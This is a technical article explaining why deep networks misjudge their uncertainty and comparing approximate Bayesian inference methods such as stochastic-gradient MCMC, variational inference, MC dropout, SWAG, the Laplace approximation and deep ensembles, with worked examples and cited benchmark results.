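# Benchmarking Approximate Bayesian Inference in Deep Learning: Uncertainty, Robustness and Cost

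## Why deep networks misjudge their uncertainty, and what averaging over weights should repair

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training so that the function's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. A classifier is a network that gives each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, a probability for every class in a fixed list and predicts the most probable one. People act on these probabilities. For example, a hospital might send a scan to a radiologist whenever the top class gets a probability below 90%. The hospital would then miss wrong predictions made with 99% probability, which deep networks often produce, especially on inputs unlike their training data.

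Approximate Bayesian inference is a group of methods for correcting the way deep networks misjudge their uncertainty. Ordinary training yields a single set of weights, called a point estimate. A Bayesian method averages the predictions of many sets of weights that are each plausible given the data, so the result is less confident when they disagree. The exact average cannot be computed for any network of useful size, and researchers benchmark the approximations because they differ widely in quality and in the compute they need. A sensible benchmark has to start from what goes wrong in an ordinary network, which involves at least three separate mechanisms.

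### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence, and the class that receives it is the prediction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so multiplying every logit by a constant changes them. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the logits gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and tripling them raises the largest probability to 0.950. The prediction is the same each time, so accuracy does not measure whether the scale of the logits is right.

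A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

### Training keeps enlarging the logits

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average negative log probability assigned to the true class. For the logits above, if the first class is the true one, the loss is 0.408 at the original scale, 0.143 after doubling and 0.051 after tripling. The loss reaches zero only when the true class has probability one, which no finite logits can produce. Its slope with respect to the true class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class, so the slope is always negative. Even after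 a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the optimiser can still lower the loss by making the same predictions more extreme. The added confidence does no harm on the training set but has no basis on new data, where some predictions are wrong.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed this account in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) after noticing that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LeNet-5, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was far more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. On most of the image and text tasks they tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

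Their training curves are the most direct evidence for the mechanism. In a 110-layer ResNet, test error and test NLL both dropped when the learning rate fell at epoch 250. After that, test NLL got worse while test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting, which made its probabilities worse but did not reduce its accuracy. Deeper and wider networks, which have more capacity to fit the training set, had larger calibration errors. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well beyond the setting that was best for accuracy. Guo and colleagues added that they "cannot claim causality", and one of their findings, that batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations inside the network) also worsened calibration, does not obviously follow from the argument about logits. The ease of the repair supports the view that the fault is simply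 one of scale. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Changing the training target tests the effect of the loss more deliberately. Label smoothing takes a small share of the true class's target of one and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the true class's target is 0.955 and every other class's is 0.005, so the loss is lowest when the true class's logit is about 5.25 above the others, and widening the gap further no longer reduces it. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks on eight image tasks with several losses and tested them on data from other populations, scanners or places. Among networks that were not recalibrated after training,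 label smoothing combined with a penalty on low-entropy predictions gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those the ECE was half that of standard training. The choice of loss therefore affects calibration in its own right, although on several tasks the gain under shift came with worse calibration on data like the training set.

### Confidence can grow with distance from the data

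A second mechanism affects inputs unlike anything in the training set, and it follows from the shape of the function the network computes. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks can make high-confidence predictions in the outermost regions, far from the training data.

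Take any input x and scale it by a growing factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray αx eventually enters one region that it never leaves. There each logit has the form

f_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where the vector v_k and the constant a_k belong to that region. Let k* be the class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩. The gap between its logit and that of any other class j is α⟨v_k* − v_j, x⟩ plus a constant, and it grows in proportion to α. The softmax probability of class k* therefore tends to one. The proof needs no two classes to share the same vector v in that region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network, and the result then covers almost every direction x. Convolutional and residual layers fall under it, as do max and average pooling. A transformer, whose attention layers are not piecewise affine, lies outside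 the theorem.

Temperature scaling does not help here. Dividing the logits by a fixed number makes the gap between them grow more slowly, but confidence still approaches one.

The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because their pixel values lie in a fixed range. To measure how much of the problem remains, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. When they clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending on the training set, still received more than 95% confidence. The problem is milder for ordinary unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs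 of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed noise. For the last two, a sensible value would be near 0.1, because the network chooses among ten classes.

Special training can reduce some of this overconfidence. When Hein and colleagues penalised confident predictions on noise images and on the nearby images where confidence was highest, confidence fell to 0.100 on noise and 0.263 on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like the training images but show other classes, it stayed at 0.764, the same as without the penalty. Realistic images of unfamiliar classes are harder to imitate during training than noise, and they are probably the more common problem in use.

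### Weights that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere

The third mechanism is that the training set rarely determines the weights uniquely. Many settings of the weights fit it equally well but can lead to opposite predictions on a new input. This would remain true even if the logits were perfectly scaled.

Suppose a classifier with two weights reads chest X-rays. Its first input, x₁, is +1 if the lung has a shadow and −1 if it is clear. Its second, x₂, is +1 if the film carries the mark of the emergency ward's scanner and −1 if it does not. The probability of disease is 1/(1 + exp(−z)) with z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is a softmax over two classes with the other logit held at zero. In the training data, every sick patient has both the shadow and the scanner mark, and every healthy patient has neither, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. The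 weight pairs (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) therefore all give sick patients a probability of 0.982. But for a new patient with a shadow on the lung and a film from a different scanner, they give 0.982, 0.5 and 0.018 respectively.

Ordinary training keeps one pair of weights and discards the rest. The choice is arbitrary because, with x₁ equal to x₂, the two weights receive identical updates at every step, so w₁ − w₂ keeps the value set by the random start. A network that happens to rely on the scanner mark scores perfectly on any test set from the same hospital and fails at the next one with full confidence. In a deep network, the same ambiguity involves millions of weights. *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024), a paper defending Bayesian deep learning, describes the distribution of plausible weights as highly multimodal, meaning it has many separate peaks, and lists this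 among the field's lasting obstacles.

### Whether current pretrained models are still overconfident

The networks that Guo and colleagues examined are now almost a decade old or older. Most current systems start from a large model pretrained on a huge general collection of images or text, and the evidence that these systems are overconfident is more mixed.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that vision transformers were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then tested three later designs with heavy pretraining, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.094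 against 0.038). Corrupting the images with blur, noise or fog lowered both the accuracy and the ECE of the newer models. Their ECE fell because corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy, as it did in older networks, and this happened to offset their initial underconfidence. After the models were fine-tuned on skin-lesion images, calibration error again rose with classification error. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence; pretraining data, regularisation and architecture are all candidates.

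Pretraining generally seems to improve calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and a comparison across model sizes indicated that the gain came from pretraining rather than scale. Correcting the fine-tuned models' probabilities after training still improved their calibration considerably.

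With language models, the dividing line is between pretraining, in which a base model learns only to predict the next piece of text, and the later stage in which developers tune it to follow instructions and converse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, reading the probabilities of the four answer letters directly from the logits.

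| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.81 | 69.12 | 0.0664 | 0.1666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.04 | 79.30 | 0.0572 | 0.1087 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.72 | 72.98 | 0.0425 | 0.2415 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.40 | 83.16 | 0.0397 | 0.1373 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.47 | 58.14 | 0.0619 | 0.4214 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.98 | 74.49 | 0.1028 | 0.2453 |

The tuned versions in the table used their normal chat format. Tuning and this format together raised the ECE by an average of 15.8 percentage points, and all but 2.7 of these came from the tuning itself. These values are not comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, because this ECE covers all four answer options and theirs covers only the top class. The chat format also affects confidence through the role to which an answer is assigned. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer once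 as the model's and once as the user's, and the model's probability that the answer was true was on average 15.8 points higher when it was presented as the model's own. The six models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems of autumn 2026 may behave differently.

*SupportCal* (2026) also reports that base models are generally better calibrated than their tuned versions, in this case on medical exam questions, and both it and *BaseCal* (2026) use the base model as a reference for correcting the tuned one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found base models "remarkably calibrated" even at the level of meaning, where differently worded answers with the same content count as one. It explains this by the link between calibration and optimal loss. If a simple adjustment of the probabilities could still lower the loss, training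 is incomplete. That argument holds for loss on new data, which may also explain the contrast with the older image classifiers. They trained on the same few tens of thousands of images for hundreds of epochs, whereas much of what a language model reads in pretraining is new to it. Instruction tuning drops the pretraining objective. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work for the worse calibration that follows: the reward models used in tuning favour confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct, and optimising for human preference concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of others that may also be right.

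Some evaluations ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage instead of computing it from the logits. Scale AI uses such statements to compute calibration error on the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Calibration looks much worse in these evaluations. *BAS* (2026) reports ECE values typically between 60% and 90% for five language models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, before a correction fitted on held-out questions reduced them to low single digits. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most instruction-tuned and text-reasoning models had an ECE above 0.25 in the majority of settings when they stated their confidence in answers about images. However, a stated percentage is generated text, not the softmax probability that Bayesian methods average.

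Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident depends on how it was trained, so in a benchmark, a method that always lowers confidence will look good on some networks and bad on others.

### Prior, posterior and the Bayesian model average

Bayesian inference treats the weights, written together as θ, as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. It starts from a prior p(θ), which assigns a plausibility to every setting of the weights before any data arrive. A common choice is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to all the labels in the training data D; for independent examples it is the product of the softmax probabilities of the true classes. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the training data and the prior:

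p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D), with p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

Ordinary training is closely related to this formula. Minus the logarithm of the numerator is the summed NLL plus a term from the prior, and with a Gaussian prior that term is weight decay. Training with weight decay therefore searches for a single high point of the posterior. The Bayesian prediction for a new input x uses the whole distribution:

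p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/S) Σ_s p(y | x, θ_s)

This is the Bayesian model average. The sum on the right approximates it with S sets of weights θ₁, …, θ_S drawn from the posterior. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√S if the draws are independent and really come from the posterior (Vadera, Li and colleagues, 2022, in *URSABench*, a benchmark suite for these methods), but such draws are difficult to obtain.

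The obstacle is the evidence, p(D), the integral over all possible weights that normalizes the posterior. It has no closed-form solution because the softmax makes the likelihood too complicated a function of θ. Vadera and colleagues note that this is already true of logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Summing over a grid is also infeasible, since ten points per weight would require 10^100 evaluations for a network with 100 weights, each with a pass over the full training set. Another method is to draw weights at random from the prior and average their likelihoods. This is correct in principle, but the weights that fit the data well contribute almost the entire integral and occupy a region so small that, in practice, random draws never land in it. By comparison, a network that assigns equal probability to ten classes gives 50,000 labels a joint probability of only 10^−50,000.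 There are also many regions of well-fitting weights, so measuring one does not give the total.

Averaging over weights should repair some of these mechanisms more directly than others, and it most directly addresses weights that the data leave undetermined. In the X-ray example with equal Gaussian priors on both weights, the data narrow down w₁ + w₂ but leave w₁ − w₂ as uncertain as before. The logit for the patient from the other scanner is w₁ − w₂, whose distribution is symmetric around zero. The average probability is therefore 0.5, which reflects the lack of evidence, whereas the point estimate might have been 0.982 or 0.018. Because the data contain no information about w₁ − w₂, the answer for this patient comes entirely from the prior. A badly chosen prior would therefore do damage on just such unfamiliar inputs, where even exact Bayesian averaging can fail.

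Far from the data, each sampled ReLU network still tends towards full confidence, so averaging helps only to the extent that the samples become confident in different classes. If two networks each give probability one to a different class, their average gives each class 0.5, but if they agree, the average stays at one. Averaging also reduces the overconfidence caused by inflated logits, because the posterior includes weights with more moderate logits that fit the data nearly as well. On data like the training set, though, temperature scaling achieves much of the same correction with very little computation.

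In all of these cases, the confidence of the averaged prediction is at most the mean confidence of its samples, because the largest class probability in an average can't exceed the average of the largest class probabilities. Averaging therefore moves confidence in the right direction when the individual networks are overconfident. When they are underconfident, like the ConvNeXt of Hekler and colleagues, averaging can make calibration worse even while it improves accuracy.

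### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that the outcome is inherently uncertain or that the network lacks the data to predict it. Posterior samples make it possible to distinguish these cases using entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two classes is 0.693.

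Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. Data uncertainty, also known as aleatoric uncertainty, is the average of the entropies of the individual samples; it would remain even for someone who knew the right weights. Knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is the difference:

H((1/S) Σ_s p_s) − (1/S) Σ_s H(p_s)

where p_s is the vector of class probabilities from sample s. The difference is never negative, and it is zero only if all samples make the same prediction.

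Suppose that in a two-class problem, one posterior sample gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has a total entropy of 0.693. Each sample alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the data part is 0.325 and the knowledge part is the remaining 0.368. If both samples predict 0.5 instead, the average and the total entropy are unchanged, but the data part is 0.693 and the knowledge part is zero. In the first case, more training examples of the right type could resolve the disagreement between the samples, so it makes sense to collect them or ask an expert. In the second case, more examples would only confirm that the outcome is uncertain.

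The split is only as reliable as the weight samples used to compute it. A point estimate has a knowledge part of zero for every input because it uses a single network, so there is no disagreement between predictions to measure. An approximate method whose samples lie close together in weight space also gives a knowledge part near zero. If two samples both assign probability 0.99 to the same wrong class, total entropy is 0.056 and the knowledge part is zero, as it would be for a correct answer that the data firmly support.

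## The approximate inference methods to compare

Approximate inference methods differ in how many of the posterior's peaks, or modes, they reach and in how they describe the region around each one. Some keep a single point at each mode, while others fit a Gaussian or draw samples without assuming a shape. These choices largely determine where each method fails.

### Stochastic gradient sampling

Classical samplers, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), process the whole training set at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced the full training set with small random batches. Their method, SGLD, is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a network, with added noise. Each step draws n of the N training examples and changes the weights by

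Δθ = (ε/2) [∇ log p(θ) + (N/n) Σ_i ∇ log p(y_i | x_i, θ)] + η, with η ~ N(0, ε)

The factor N/n scales the batch up to the size of the training set. The gradient moves the weights towards higher posterior probability, and the noise η keeps them from settling at the peak. Because the variance of the noise equals the step size ε, the weights spread about as widely as the posterior.

The balance is easy to calculate for a single weight whose posterior is Gaussian with variance s². If the gradient is exact, the values visited in a long run have variance s²/(1 − ε/(4s²)), which is a third too large when ε = s² and 1% too large when ε = 0.04s². Random batches add further noise with variance (ε/2)²V per step, where V is the variance of the gradient estimate. This variance is proportional to ε², whereas that of the injected noise is proportional to ε. If V is 10⁶, the batch noise has 25 times the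 variance of the injected noise at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1/400 of it at ε = 10⁻⁸. SGLD therefore behaves like ordinary training at first and gradually becomes a sampler as the steps get smaller.

SGLD converges to the posterior only if its step sizes have an infinite sum, so that the weights can reach any region, and their squares have a finite sum. It assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps. In practice, small steps make successive samples nearly identical. Welling and Teh acknowledged this problem and proposed weighting each sample by its step size, so that the many similar samples at the end do not dominate the average.

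A version with momentum covers more ground. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, first proved that HMC goes wrong if one simply gives it gradients from small batches. The batch noise keeps adding energy, and the distribution of the weights drifts towards a uniform one. They corrected this with friction, which removes the added energy:

θ ← θ + εr

r ← r − ε∇Ũ(θ) − εCr + N(0, 2(C − B̂)ε)

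Here r is the momentum, Ũ is the batch estimate of the negative log posterior, C is the friction and B̂ is an estimate of the batch noise. The simplest choice is B̂ = 0, which leaves an error that disappears as ε shrinks. With very high friction, past gradients no longer affect the updates and the method reduces to SGLD.

Neither sampler moves easily between modes, because the small steps that keep the sampling accurate are too small to carry the weights out of one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, let the step size rise and fall repeatedly. For K steps divided into M cycles, the step size at step k is

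α_k = (α₀/2) [cos(π · mod(k − 1, ⌈K/M⌉) / ⌈K/M⌉) + 1]

Each cycle starts with the large step size α₀, which pushes the weights out of the current mode, and the step size then falls to near zero. The method trains the network without added noise early in the cycle and switches to sampling once the steps are small. On an artificial 25-mode distribution, four chains of SGLD found 4 modes in a total of 200,000 steps, while four cyclical chains found all 25.

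Zhang and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 over four cycles, taking three samples per cycle. The 12 samples formed four clusters in weight space, while the ordinary sampler's formed only one. Test error was 23.61% for SGD, 23.23% for SGLD and 20.55% for cyclical SGLD. A snapshot ensemble, which uses the same cycles but saves one network per cycle and adds no noise, had an error of 20.83%. Visiting several modes therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of cyclical SGLD's gain over SGD, and sampling around them accounted for the rest.

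The cyclical method has weaker theoretical support than SGLD. Its convergence proof omits the noise-free part of each cycle. The number of samples from a mode depends on the schedule rather than on the mode's posterior probability, and Zhang and colleagues weighted all samples equally because the samples had similar likelihoods. They also found that the method worked better with tempering, which means sampling from a distribution proportional to p(θ | D)^(1/T) with a temperature T other than one. A benchmark should report T because a tempered sampler targets a different distribution from the Bayesian posterior.

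### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. It chooses a simple family of distributions q(θ), such as Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ)], which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Computing the divergence from the posterior directly would require the intractable evidence p(D). Substituting Bayes' rule into the definition and rearranging gives

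log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D))

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the sum of the first two terms on the right lowers the last term by the same amount. Neither of the first two terms contains p(D). Because the last term is never negative, the sum of the first two cannot exceed the left side, so it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The first term favors weights that fit the labels, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

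*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) made this practical for ordinary network training with Bayes by Backprop. The method gives every weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and treats the weights as independent, so q is a diagonal Gaussian. Each step draws standard Gaussian noise ε, sets θ = μ + σε, and computes the gradient of the negative ELBO at θ by ordinary backpropagation to update μ and σ. The optimiser adjusts σ through a parameter ρ, with σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), so σ is always positive. This doubles the number of parameters, but the user can generate as many weight samples as they want by drawing new noise.

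A diagonal Gaussian has only one mode, and minimizing the KL divergence does little to make it spread over several. If the posterior had ten equal, well-separated modes, a q that matched one of them perfectly would have a divergence of only log 10, about 2.3. A q that stretched across the gaps between modes, where the posterior is almost zero, would have a much larger divergence.

Within a mode, treating the weights as independent can remove most of the knowledge uncertainty. In the X-ray example, the data determine w₁ + w₂, but only the prior constrains w₁ − w₂. If the posterior is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for the sum and 1.41 for the difference, the best diagonal Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.20 for both. Widening the difference would also widen the sum, which would include weights that fit the data badly. The patient from the other scanner has logit w₁ − w₂,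 so the sampled predictions for that patient would vary much less than they should.

Bayes by Backprop also trains poorly on larger networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, list several proposed reasons, including noisy gradients and unsuitable priors. Their method uses natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the distribution q rather than its parameters μ and σ. For a Gaussian q, the resulting update divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, as Newton's method does, and derives σ from the same curvature. An earlier method of this type, VOGN, estimated the curvature from each example's squared gradient, which roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

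Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), which Shen and colleagues adapted from an algorithm of 2020, avoids this extra work. It repeats five operations, separately for each weight:

1. Draw θ from the current Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, and compute the batch gradient ĝ of the average loss at θ.
2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ².
3. Update g and h, the running averages of the gradient and the curvature.
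4. Move the mean: m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and δ the weight decay.
5. Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)), where λ is usually the number of training examples N.

The curvature estimate is correct on average for a quadratic loss. If the gradient at θ is a + h(θ − m), multiplying it by (θ − m)/σ² gives h on average, since θ − m has mean zero and variance σ². Single estimates can be negative, however, and a negative h + δ would make σ undefined. IVON therefore adds a correction to the running average. With u = h + δ and d = (1 − β)(h − ĥ), where β is the averaging rate, the new value of h + δ is

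u − d + d²/(2u) = (u² + (u − d)²)/(2u)

which is positive whenever u is.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.022, compared with 76.6% and 0.038 for SGD. Training took about as long as with AdamW, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight. IVON also trained a language model with 773 million parameters from scratch and reached a perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per token) of 12.6, against 13.0 for AdamW. For the language model comparison, however, Shen and colleagues tuned IVON's settings on a smaller model and took the AdamW settings from earlier work. They also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, but they leave the reason open.

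IVON optimises the ELBO much better than Bayes by Backprop, but its posterior is still a diagonal Gaussian around one mode, with the same limitation in the X-ray example. The parameter λ also needs reporting, because a value above N narrows the Gaussian, much as a temperature below one does in sampling.

Researchers still use IVON. For example, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) applies it to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input, and averages predictions over weights drawn from the fitted Gaussian. Benchmarks from before 2024 that use the spelling "iVON" tested the earlier algorithm.

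Other variational methods relax the diagonal Gaussian assumption. Rank-1 variational inference places the distribution on a low-rank part of the weights and allows it to have several components. Stein variational gradient descent uses no formula for q and instead trains a set of networks together while pushing them apart in weight space.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each training step. It is normally turned off at prediction time, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network T times and averaging the outputs. The method works on any network already trained with dropout.

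Gal and Ghahramani justify Monte Carlo dropout as variational inference. If M is a trained weight matrix and z is a vector of random zeros and ones, then M · diag(z) is M with random columns set to zero. The distribution of these matrices is the approximate posterior q. Gal and Ghahramani show that the usual dropout loss with weight decay approximates the variational objective for a deep Gaussian process, a model that places a distribution directly on functions. In one test, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and predicted values far beyond the measured period. Both standard and Monte Carlo dropout gave implausible predictions, but those from Monte Carlo dropout came with large uncertainty.

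The weak point of dropout is the width of its approximate posterior q. If each unit stays on with probability p, a sum of inputs x_i with weights m_i has variance p(1 − p) Σ(m_i x_i)². This formula does not include the number of training examples, so although more data narrows the true posterior, the spread of the dropout samples hardly changes unless the trained weights change or someone adjusts the dropout rate. The rate therefore has to be tuned, and a benchmark that keeps a rate chosen for accuracy may misjudge the method.

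Dropout also covers less of the posterior than the form of q might suggest, because all samples share the same trained matrices and so don't include the different solutions that separate training runs would find. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark on real-world image and text data, therefore treats dropout as an approximation of one mode. Gal and Ghahramani call q highly multimodal because every column is either present or zero.

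### SWAG

Weights keep moving during SGD if the learning rate stays high, because every batch gives a slightly different gradient. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights along this path, which often gives a more accurate network than the final weights. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, which also records how far the weights move and fits a Gaussian to them.

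The procedure starts from a trained network and continues training with a constant learning rate, saving the weights at intervals. A running average of the weights gives the mean θ̄. A running average of their squares, minus the square of the mean, gives each weight's variance. If the saved values of one weight are 1.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.2, its mean is 1.1 and its variance is 1.26 − 1.21 = 0.05. The deviations of the most recent saved weights from the average supply a second, low-rank covariance matrix, which records which weights move together. New weights then come from

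θ ~ N(θ̄, ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank))

The factor of one half is needed because each of the two matrices estimates the full variance. The low-rank part lets SWAG represent some of the correlations that a diagonal Gaussian misses, but only in directions in which the weights moved. In the X-ray example, SGD never changes w₁ − w₂, so SWAG would assign no uncertainty to it.

SWAG assumes that the weights SGD visits are distributed roughly like the posterior. This assumption is fragile because it depends on the step size. In the single-weight calculation for SGLD, the variance of the visited values without injected noise is about s² · εV/4, which equals the posterior variance s² only if the step size is 4/V. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the fitted variance, although the posterior is unchanged. Maddox and colleagues found that the Gaussian did approximate the shape of the true posterior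 in their experiments, so the assumption can hold reasonably well with suitable settings. Because the learning rate used for collecting weights still affects the estimated uncertainty, a fair comparison tunes it on held-out data.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior after ordinary training, without continuing the training at all. At a peak of the log posterior the slope is zero, so the log posterior near the trained weights θ* is approximately a constant minus ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where H is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. This is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. With a Gaussian prior of variance γ² on each weight,

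H = I/γ² − Σ_i ∇² log p(y_i | x_i, θ*)

The sharper the peak, the narrower the Gaussian. In a model with a very broad prior and a single weight, which is the logit of a yes–no outcome, 90 positives among 100 examples give a fitted probability of 0.9. Each example contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the curvature, so H is 9 and the standard deviation of the weight is 0.33. With 900 positives among 1,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.11. The spread responds directly to the amount of data, unlike the spread from dropout.

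The full Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is far too large for a deep network. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021), which accompanies a software library for the method, describes the usual simplifications. Most implementations replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which can't have negative curvature, and then keep only part of it. A diagonal version ignores all interactions between weights. A Kronecker-factored version keeps interactions within each layer in compressed form. By default, the library treats only the last layer as uncertain and fixes earlier layers at their trained values.

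Each simplification has its own drawback. In the X-ray example, the full Hessian would leave w₁ − w₂ as uncertain as it was under the prior, but its diagonal gives the same standard deviation of 0.20 as diagonal variational inference. A last-layer version does not represent uncertainty about which features the earlier layers should have extracted. If those layers have discarded the shadow on the lung and kept the scanner mark, it represents uncertainty only about how to use the mark. All versions assume that the trained weights are at a peak, which they are not if training stopped early.

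Sampling weights from the fitted Gaussian and running the network can work badly, because the Gauss–Newton matrix describes a linearised network rather than the real one. Daxberger and colleagues therefore recommend linearised predictions. These treat each logit as a linear function of the weights near θ*, so that the logits themselves are Gaussian with covariance JᵀH⁻¹J, where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. With two classes, a logit with mean μ and variance v gives a probability of about

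σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 4 alone gives a probability of 0.982. With a variance of 9 it gives 0.867.

This formula also limits the confidence of ReLU networks far from the data. Scaling an input by a large α multiplies the logit's mean by about α and its variance by about α². The growth cancels in the ratio, so for the values above the probability levels off at 0.894. With temperature scaling instead, it would still approach one.

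The prior variance γ² strongly affects these results because it determines the spread in every direction that the data do not constrain. One can tune it on held-out data or choose the value that maximises the Laplace estimate of the evidence, which needs no held-out data. Most other approximate methods do not provide this estimate.

### Deep ensembles and whether they are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, build a deep ensemble by training several networks separately from different random starts and averaging their predicted probabilities. The method needs no theory of the posterior. They train each network with a proper scoring rule, such as the NLL, which is a loss whose average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. An ensemble typically has five to ten networks.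 The different starts usually lead to different modes of the posterior, and the ensemble keeps one point from each.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented this as a non-Bayesian alternative, and there are good reasons to agree. Every member has equal weight, whatever the posterior probability of its mode. As members are added, their average converges to the average over the solutions that training tends to reach, rather than to the Bayesian average. The difference is clearest when the loss has a single minimum. In the X-ray example with weight decay, every run ends at the same weights, with w₁ equal to w₂. All members then give the patient from the other scanner a probability of 0.5, and the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty is zero, although the posterior for w₁ − w₂ is still wide.

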